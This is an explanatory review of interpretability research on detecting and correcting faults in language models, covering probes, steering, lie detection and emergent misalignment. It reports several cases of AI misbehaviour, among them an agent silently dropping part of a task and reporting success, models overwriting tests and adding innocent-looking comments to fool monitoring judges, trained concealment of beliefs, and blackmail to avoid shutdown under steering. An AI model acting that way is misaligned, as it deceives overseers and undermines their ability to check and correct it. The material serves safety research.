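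Averaging over token positions causes a similar problem in long texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A common type of probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose that 20 tokens of a prompt ask for help with a cyberattack and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a 10,000-token prompt containing the same request, the average is about −0.99, so the probe doesn't flag it.

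Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the request in both prompts, but one stray token could then trigger a false alarm. One probe that Kramár and colleagues designed averages the scores over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. Their new designs handled long prompts better, but jailbreaks and conversations with many turns remained difficult.

### When the dictionary lacks the concept

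A sparse autoencoder can describe an internal state only using the features in its dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such features were good enough to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B's internal states for about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 prompts from other collections.

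To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They made others harmless by changing the request, for example to ask only how many words the harmful text contained. The test prompts included kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that weren't in the detectors' training data.

A simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new datasets. The sparse autoencoder's best single feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on fresh prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the new datasets. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

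The researchers had expected the opposite, that a detector built from a few meaningful features would ignore accidental differences between harmful and harmless prompts, while a probe that could use every number in the internal state would learn them.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the internal states. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original states, but on the new collections they scored 0.048 lower. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some information that mattered in new settings. Its dictionary may have lacked important features, harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may represent accidental differences just as well as the ones that matter. The researchers suspected a mixture of these causes.

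The autoencoder did help the researchers find flaws in their data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which showed them that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before training the linear probe, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's success. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too.

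After these and other disappointing results, the Google DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison is strong evidence for using a linear probe when people can name a fault and collect examples of it, but it provides less evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

### Lies unlike the training examples

The linear probe scored nearly perfectly on harmful requests, but studies of deception are much less encouraging about how well probes generally work in new settings.

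Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that models were instructed to tell. With the most data and access the study allowed, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie, but only 0.67 on other kinds. They did worst when a model under pressure from a harmful request gave an answer it wouldn't normally choose. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

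More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies, even as they got better at detecting familiar ones. Giving them access to more layers sometimes had the same effect. The researchers suggest the probes were learning details specific to one kind of lie. An evaluator who tested them only on that kind would have missed the decline.

A probe can fail in a new setting even though the model's internal states contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it hid the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test. A probe trained directly on examples of underperformance reached 0.869.

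The researchers then split the internal states into 100 main directions of variation and looked for a subset that would work across settings. A probe that used about 14 of these directions, still trained only on role-play, scored 0.832 on underperformance, but the researchers needed labelled examples of underperformance to choose the directions. When a language model instead chose them from descriptions of what each one represented, without labelled examples, the score was 0.662. An evaluator facing an unknown form of deception would also lack labelled examples.

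#### Probes that learned something else

Some probes never learned to detect lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the false answers always came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

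The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. One probe reads the model's internal state as the model answers "Did you lie?" Its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

To test what the probes had learned, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, apparently because they treated following the instruction as a sign of truth. The exception did badly on other tests.

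Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples including true answers that broke an instruction and false answers that followed it. It scored 0.976 when both answers came after the same instruction. This is encouraging, but the training addresses only the misleading clues they had identified. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for misleading clues and still scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers. Their definition of a lie is also debatable. It includes anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, so it covers a model playing a flat-earther on request, which may not be deceiving anyone.

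Success in a new setting can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

#### From prompted lies to trained ones

It is easy to instruct a model to lie, but evaluators worry more about models that have learned in training to conceal something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *"Did you lie?"*, made 13 such models. One used feminine word forms when translating into French for a user it believed was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers used the models' written reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs they denied. They had found little evidence of such beliefs in most of the test models from earlier studies.

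They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The median for a standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies. The median for the "Did you lie?" probe, which they had developed, fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Balanced accuracy hides how many lies a detector misses. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probes would flag 1 percent of a collection of ordinary replies. If the probes also flagged only 1 percent of the honest replies in the test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the standard probe caught about 5 percent of lies. The "Did you lie?" probe would have caught about 31 percent. The standard probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so its scores separated lies from honest replies better than its performance at that threshold suggests. A better threshold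 would have helped, but setting one requires examples of the lies in question.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief would be much harder for such a judge to catch.

Even results on prompted lies can be too optimistic. A widely used deception probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies at a 1 percent false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the original code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

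### Faults that show only across many steps

An AI agent can deceive by leaving something out. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs on Spotify and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. To detect the omission, an evaluator has to connect the request, the notice and the final report. A probe that scores each token separately may not flag any of them.

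The researchers trained probes to detect misleading reports and tested them on runs by Gemini models. The probe for false claims had a high AUROC of 0.979, but when they set its threshold to give false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained false claims. It caught 21 at a false alarm rate of 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent.

Those false alarms add up over a long task. The runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, a 5 percent rate per turn would flag about 56 percent of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56), and a 1 percent rate would flag about 15 percent. Alarms within a run probably tend to cluster, which would lower these figures, but a rate that is acceptable for one reply can still be far too high for an agent.

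With only 37 positive cases, the true detection rate at the strictest threshold could be anywhere from about 8 to 35 percent. The researchers also ran Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's internal states rather than Gemini's. The experiment therefore shows what one model's states reveal about another model's text, and the probes may miss anything that Gemini computed but didn't write. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about omissions, because only two of the 39 misleading runs contained no false claim.

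### Bias that ordinary tests miss

An auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates by gender usually changes "man" to "woman" in an application and compares the results. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* does this inside the model instead. The researchers remove gender from the text, find a direction in the internal states that represents it, and then push the state along that direction:

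new state = h − (the part of h along the gender direction) + λv

Here h is the original state and v is the gender direction. Subtracting the part of h that already lies along v gives every applicant a neutral starting point. The researchers then vary λ from −1 to 1, which moves the state from masculine to feminine, and measure how steeply the model's decision changes.

They applied this method to 1,000 loan applicants, whom four models classified as good or bad credit risks. They also ran two tests that change only the text, one stating the applicant's gender and the other adding a first name that is almost exclusively male or female. The table shows how much more often each model rated men as bad risks, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated women as bad risks more often.

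| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 4.26 | 5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.16 | 2.94 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | −1.10 | 1.84 | 3.66 |

An auditor who used only the usual test would have found Llama 3.1 nearly unbiased. The names support the steering result, so the bias wasn't just a product of tampering with the model. But they also show that a text-based test could find it. The choice of names mattered a great deal: when the researchers included names that were at least 90 percent male or female, Llama's gap fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points. Steering can therefore tell an auditor that a better text-based test is worth looking for. (The steering figures are slopes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the other columns.)

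Steering doesn't always agree with other tests, however. In a task about criminal trials, pushing the internal states towards the direction for Black speakers made all four models convict more often. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often than white ones. For a legal model called Saul-7B, the gap was about 20 points under steering and about 15 points the other way when race was stated. Models may react differently to stated race than to subtle cues, or the direction may represent something other than race. An auditor can't determine from the steering result alone which defendants the model would treat unfairly in practice.

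Goyal and colleagues found that internal access helped little in another kind of fairness audit, which estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Reading the classifier's hidden layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, and more queries usually helped more. This is consistent with the credit results, because the difference is defined by the model's outputs, so enough outputs will reveal it. Internal readings are more useful when auditors don't know which inputs would bring out a bias.

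### When a cheating model explains itself

A language model that reads another model's output can miss reward hacking when the output contains a reassuring explanation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) examines models that could cheat on coding tasks by overwriting the tests. Language models acting as judges often missed the cheating when comments or print statements made it look innocent. When such a judge monitored training, the share of cheating answers that had an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, apparently because training favoured cheating that the judge let through.

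The internal signal that Goodfire found suggests that a probe might still catch some of these cases. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in the internal states before they appear in the final output, and persist throughout the written reasoning. A misleading comment at the end of the code can't remove a signal that came earlier. However, these results come from a single benchmark, and the signals' timing varied between models.

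A judge that reads text can recognise a kind of cheating that was absent from a probe's training examples, as long as the code makes the cheating obvious. Probes and judges should therefore disagree most about cheating that is well disguised or unfamiliar. To find out how much a probe adds, a developer would have to count the cases that the probe catches and the judge misses, because their separate detection rates don't give this number.

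### How much a second instrument adds

Suppose two instruments each miss 20 percent of faults. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20 percent of the faults the first missed, so together they miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that 15 percent of faults are invisible to both. Out of 1,000 faults, neither instrument can find 150. Each instrument misses 200 in all, so it also misses 50 of the 850 visible ones. If these remaining errors are independent, both instruments miss 50 × 50 / 850, or about 3, of the visible faults. Together they miss about 153 out of 1,000, or 15.3 percent. Further instruments with the same blind spot add almost nothing:

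| Instruments | Faults missed if all errors are independent | Faults missed if 15% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 15.3% |
| Three | 0.8% | 15.02% |

A weaker instrument can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one. If the first instrument misses 20 percent of faults, adding one that independently misses 40 percent would reduce the joint miss rate to 8 percent.

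A fair comparison between one instrument and several holds the total false alarm rate fixed. If an alarm from either of two instruments counts and each flags 5 percent of sound cases, together they flag up to 10 percent. If both have to agree, false alarms become rarer, but two independent instruments that each miss 20 percent of faults would together miss 36 percent. In the *AgentDecept* experiment, the probe for false claims caught all 37 relevant runs at a 5 percent false alarm rate. A combination of three probes, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, caught only 29 of 39 at the same rate. The extra probes accounted for some of the allowed false alarms but found few extra faults.

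The *Constitutional Classifiers++* experiments show a clear gain from combining detectors at a fixed false alarm rate. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude's safeguards. A probe combined with a small language model that read the text missed fewer attacks than either did alone. This pair also beat a combination of two language models, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's scores than the two language models' scores were with each other. The researchers used the test data to choose the best weights for combining the scores, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

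Kramár and colleagues had similar success with requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide. This can happen because the probe is sometimes right about a clear case that the language model would get wrong.

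These experiments concern harmful requests, where the evidence is in the conversation and people can label many examples. They don't show that the same pair would catch a model hiding its own goals. The probe for Claude also learned from labels that a text-reading model supplied, so both could miss any type of attack that this model consistently labelled as harmless.

Two instruments that look different may use much the same information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a group of simpler detectors didn't consistently improve on the simpler detectors alone. This is unsurprising, since an autoencoder works from the same internal state as an ordinary probe and discards some of it. In software security, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) similarly found that two tools that extracted identical features from software packages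 almost always agreed. Pairs that used different methods generally did better, but this depended on how the tools detected malicious code, not on the category they belonged to.

Instruments complement each other when they use different evidence, such as text and internal states, or were trained on different examples. Developers can check this by running two instruments on the same known faults and counting how many both miss.

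### What a clean result is worth

When faults are not known in advance, counting the overlap between two instruments' findings can make an evaluator overconfident. In the example with 1,000 faults, each instrument finds 800, and both find the same 753. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations, and their method would give an estimated total of 800 × 800 / 753, or about 850 faults. An evaluator would conclude that the two instruments had together found 847 of 850. The estimate omits the 150 faults that neither instrument can detect because it assumes that the instruments' errors are independent.

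A second clean result can mislead when both instruments miss the same faults. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a serious fault, and each instrument misses 20 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. One clean result lowers the chance of a fault to 2.3 percent. A second would lower it to 0.5 percent if the instruments' errors were independent, but only to about 1.8 percent if there were 15 percent of faults that neither could detect.

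Those figures assume a kind of fault that the instruments usually catch. If the model had learned to lie in training, and a probe caught only 5 percent of such lies with a 1 percent false alarm rate, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. Cooney and colleagues therefore think it is plausible to use lie detectors as one tool among several, but they consider using them to establish with 95 percent confidence that a model has no hidden goal well out of reach of current methods.

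## Experiments on correcting a model through its internal states

After an evaluator finds a fault in a model, a developer could try to correct it by changing the model's internal states while it runs, using them to shape its training, or reading them for clues to what went wrong in the training data. Each method is worth using only if it improves on prompting or ordinary retraining, which don't require reading internal states.

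### Steering a model while it runs

Steering adds a direction to an internal state:

new state = h + αv

Here h is the original state, v is a direction that represents some concept, and α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the concept. If h is (2, −1, 1), v is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α is 5, the new state is (5, −1, 5), and the later layers continue from there. A simple way to find v, called the difference in means, is to average the internal states from texts that contain the concept and subtract the average from texts that don't.

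Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

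score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (three versions) | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
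| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues devised, came closest among the steering methods. It learns one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

Most replies from the other steering methods got a zero on at least one rating, which is why their scores are low. The ratings are whole numbers, so a reply with no zeros scores at least 1, and an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of the replies steered with a sparse autoencoder got a zero for something. Badly chosen steering strengths don't explain this, since the researchers picked the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

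With every steering method, stronger steering also lowered the models' ratings for following the user's instruction. At the earlier layers, the rating for the concept rose at first and then fell as the strength increased.

Bad labels may explain part of the sparse autoencoder's poor result. AxBench used labels written by a language model, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these often described single words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in online forums about subjects such as sports and cooking. With these labels, steering scored close to one of the fine-tuning methods in AxBench, though still below prompting.

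This comparison makes steering look somewhat better than it is. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they named simpler concepts, but the fine-tuning score came from the original, harder list. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

AxBench also favours prompting, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. A developer who suspects a model of disobeying instructions, or of only pretending to follow them, has less reason to rely on a prompt. The benchmark shows that steering is a poor way to get ordinary behaviour from a cooperative model, but it doesn't test whether steering can remove a fault.

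### Why a good detector may steer badly

The linear probe was among the best methods in AxBench for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose an internal state has two numbers. The first rises when a text is angry and also when it is long. The second rises by the same amount when the text is long, but anger doesn't affect it. A probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out the effect of length and detects anger perfectly.

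The second number helps the probe detect anger, but anger changes only the first number, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, and the later layers would process the text as if it were shorter than it is.

Choosing sparse autoencoder features for their ability to detect a concept doesn't solve the problem of poor steering. When Wu and colleagues did this, the autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

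Even an accurately labelled feature may feed into a part of the calculation that doesn't affect the answer. Anthropic's post on downstream connections, which presents its results as preliminary, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

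The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The one that controlled the answer about grass fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other fed into features for the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A person reading the two features' labels couldn't have told which one controlled the answer about grass.

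To test whether downstream connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one, and the researchers scored the right feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ordering would average 0.5. With the texts that most activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, Opus averaged 0.446, not much better than chance. With the downstream features as well, its average improved to 0.355.

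Ten groups is a small sample, and an average of 0.355 still means many wrong guesses. But the finding matters for safety work because auditors often have to choose between features that look alike. The same researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses, and only one of the features made it resort to blackmail when strengthened. The others connected to features for discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

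### Steering with an edited description

A natural language autoencoder offers another way to find a direction, because a researcher can edit one of its descriptions and see which way the rebuilt state moves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt a state from the original description and from an edited one, and called the difference Δ. They then steered with this formula:

new state = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

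The formula rescales Δ to α times the length of h. Using the difference between the two rebuilt states, instead of inserting the edited one directly, should cancel errors they share.

The researchers first tried this on the couplet about a hungry man and a carrot. At the end of the first line, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states suggested that it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and used the edit to steer the model at that one position. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

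However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several positions or matter more at another layer. The word "mouse" also appeared in the edited description, so the steering might have promoted that word without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but a line of code in its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of Opus's state at the end of that line, averaged the resulting directions, and steered with the average. Opus still always answered with a number, but it became much more likely to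 give an odd one. Steering with a random direction had less effect.

The edit didn't contain the answer it produced, so this result is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to make its choice. But it is weak evidence that the method can correct faults, because how often Opus gave even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. Deleting the line about the reward would also have been a simpler fix, since Opus always gave an odd number without it.

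*LatentQA* describes another tool that puts internal states into words, similar to an activation oracle, and that can also steer the model it reads towards behaviour absent from the training examples. Such results complicate Li's argument in *Introspective Interpretability* for training models to explain themselves. Li argues that an outside explainer can analyse a model but can't directly change it, whereas a model that describes itself faithfully could follow a request to stop using a patient's gender, for example. Editing a description does change the model, though so far less reliably than a developer would need.

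### Steering away from a misaligned persona

Researchers have had more success steering models away from a fault called emergent misalignment. If a developer fine-tunes a model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, the model may start giving malicious answers in unrelated areas. One such model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

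The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways.

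In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35 percent of test questions. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced their rate from 17–28 percent to about 1 percent. Adding one feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 model raised its rate to 62 percent, higher than any rate the fine-tuning produced.

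People had chosen the features to test by reading their labels, which worked better than choosing at random. Vetter and colleagues compared these features with 50 random ones per model, drawn from those that had shifted most during fine-tuning. At the most effective strength that kept the replies coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 percent of the time on average, and the chosen ones 2.2 to 4.6 percent. But only a fifth of the chosen features produced misaligned answers, and the size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered the model. A feature that was good at causing misalignment wasn't always good at removing it. In two of the models, subtracting the strongest feature failed to correct the model in all three subject areas.

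One feature is also unlikely to account for everything a misaligned model does. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced the mixture of faults in the fine-tuned models.

These are large effects on a real fault, but ordinary retraining worked at least as well. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous reply. Retraining instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. A developer who knew only that the model was misbehaving could have done the same without an autoencoder. Reading the model's internal states therefore helped more with explaining this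 kind of misalignment than with fixing it, though the researchers warn that other kinds may be harder to train away.

### Shaping what a model learns

A developer can also try to stop a model from acquiring a fault in the first place. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, are directions that represent a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. To find a vector for evil, researchers have a model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful:

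evil vector = average state in evil answers − average state in helpful answers

Ordinary steering subtracts the vector while the model runs. Preventive steering adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. If the training data contains bad advice, training will push the model's weights towards whatever makes bad advice more likely. When the added vector already makes bad advice more likely, training changes the weights less in that direction.

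Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite. It removes the unwanted concept from the model's internal states throughout training. For a single direction v of length 1, the formula is:

new state = h − (h · v)v

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v, so the formula removes exactly that part. Training then has to fit the data without making more use of the concept in that direction.

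*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventive steering with four kinds of defence that don't rely on a persona vector. When models learned by imitating examples, preventive steering was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment and left their replies coherent. In reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all, probably because a model steered towards evil makes few attempts worth rewarding.

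The best method overall was to mix ordinary examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues left out refusals and chose examples with answers to which a well-behaved model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. This prevented misalignment, let the model learn its task and kept its replies reasonably coherent. The method uses the probabilities that models assign to text, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret internal states.

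If a test measures only whether a method prevents a fault, a method that prevents learning in general can score well. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) therefore used training data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of its nine set-ups, a model was trained on reckless extreme-sports advice written in French and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The researchers compared preventive steering and concept ablation with inoculation prompting, which tells the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards.

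On average, preventive steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and concept ablation did worse. Riché and colleagues also cite a report that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent when a developer used it to train a production model. So adding a sentence to a prompt can often work as well as steering the model's internal states.

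Preventive steering had an advantage when a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech or hadn't yet learned a cipher. It worked in two of three such set-ups, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. The researchers' own method did well in all three. It trains a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, keeps them in place while the model learns its task, and then discards them. It doesn't require anyone to read the model's internal states either. These averages are all highly uncertain, and the methods ranked differently across set-ups.

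### Rewarding a model for its readings

Internal states can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. This is attractive for qualities that are expensive to check, such as whether every claim in a long answer is true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried it at Goodfire on the model Gemma 3 12B, in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or unsupported.
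2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's internal states to predict these labels.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the withdrawal or correction, and Gemma learned to make changes that scored well.

The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent. Of this, 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 came from withdrawing or correcting claims. The other 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

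Much of the benefit didn't depend on training with the probes' scores. The original Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted. The full system also made 32 attempts at each correction and used the probes to pick the best.

The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by no more than a point, and its score on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini rated its answers higher than the original model's about half the time (50.9 percent).

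Two comparisons suggest that the internal states were useful. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check every correction would have cost about $344,000 over 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. They also generated 256 corrections for each false claim and chose one, either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them. The probes' choice was successful nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's internal states contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its written grades.

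The monitor caught only 56 percent of false claims, and the model mishandled 42 percent of the caught claims. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, so a mistake it made consistently would count as a success. The researchers checked many of its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

### Whether to train on readings at all

Training a model on an instrument's readings can make those readings less reliable, even if the model never learns to conceal anything. Suppose a model makes 1,000 false claims in a test and a probe detects 900 of them. Training on the probe's readings removes nine in ten of those 900 and none of the others. That leaves 90 false claims that the probe detects and 100 that it misses.

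The model has improved and makes 81 percent fewer false claims, but the probe now misses 53 percent of those that remain, up from 10 percent before training. Anyone who relied on the probe alone would think false claims had fallen by 90 percent. The gap between the apparent and actual reductions would be wider if training had turned some faults the probe could detect into ones it couldn't.

People who oppose training a model on readings of its internal states want to use those readings only for monitoring. They expect a model trained against a monitor to learn to evade it, and the developer would then lose the evidence most needed in a serious case. OpenAI is reluctant to supervise its models' written reasoning for a similar reason.

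Prasad and colleagues accept that the risk exists but think developers can manage it. Their reward probes read the internal states of the original Gemma, whose weights stayed fixed, as it processed text from the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore change its score only by changing its text. The researchers also rewarded it for staying readable and on topic, and they didn't train it against the separate probes they used to detect false claims.

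In this experiment, learning to make good corrections was easier than learning to evade the probes. The reward probes picked corrections about as well after training as before, whether they read the original model or the trained one. Prasad and colleagues say this could change with more training than the 360 steps they ran.

The case for correcting a model through its internal states is strongest for faults that somebody can check in another way. If the probes had started to reward false corrections, a web search would have exposed the problem. A developer who trained a model to score low on a deception probe might have no such check, because the probe could be the main evidence of deception. Keeping a second instrument out of training would help only if it catches faults that the first one misses.

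Developers can also use readings less often, to choose between finished training methods instead of scoring every answer. Greenblatt's proposal to test fixes with a detector is one example. This still selects for low readings, but among a handful of methods instead of the many thousands of answers a model gives during reinforcement learning.

### From a reading to the training data

The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of bad training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, but tests of the model's behaviour showed no misalignment until the share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

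Wang and colleagues already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it in openly misaligned models. They therefore also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts designed to bring out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. A person could read 100 labels, but would still have to recognise which ones mattered. The case was also an easy one, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the researchers could compare the model with an earlier version.

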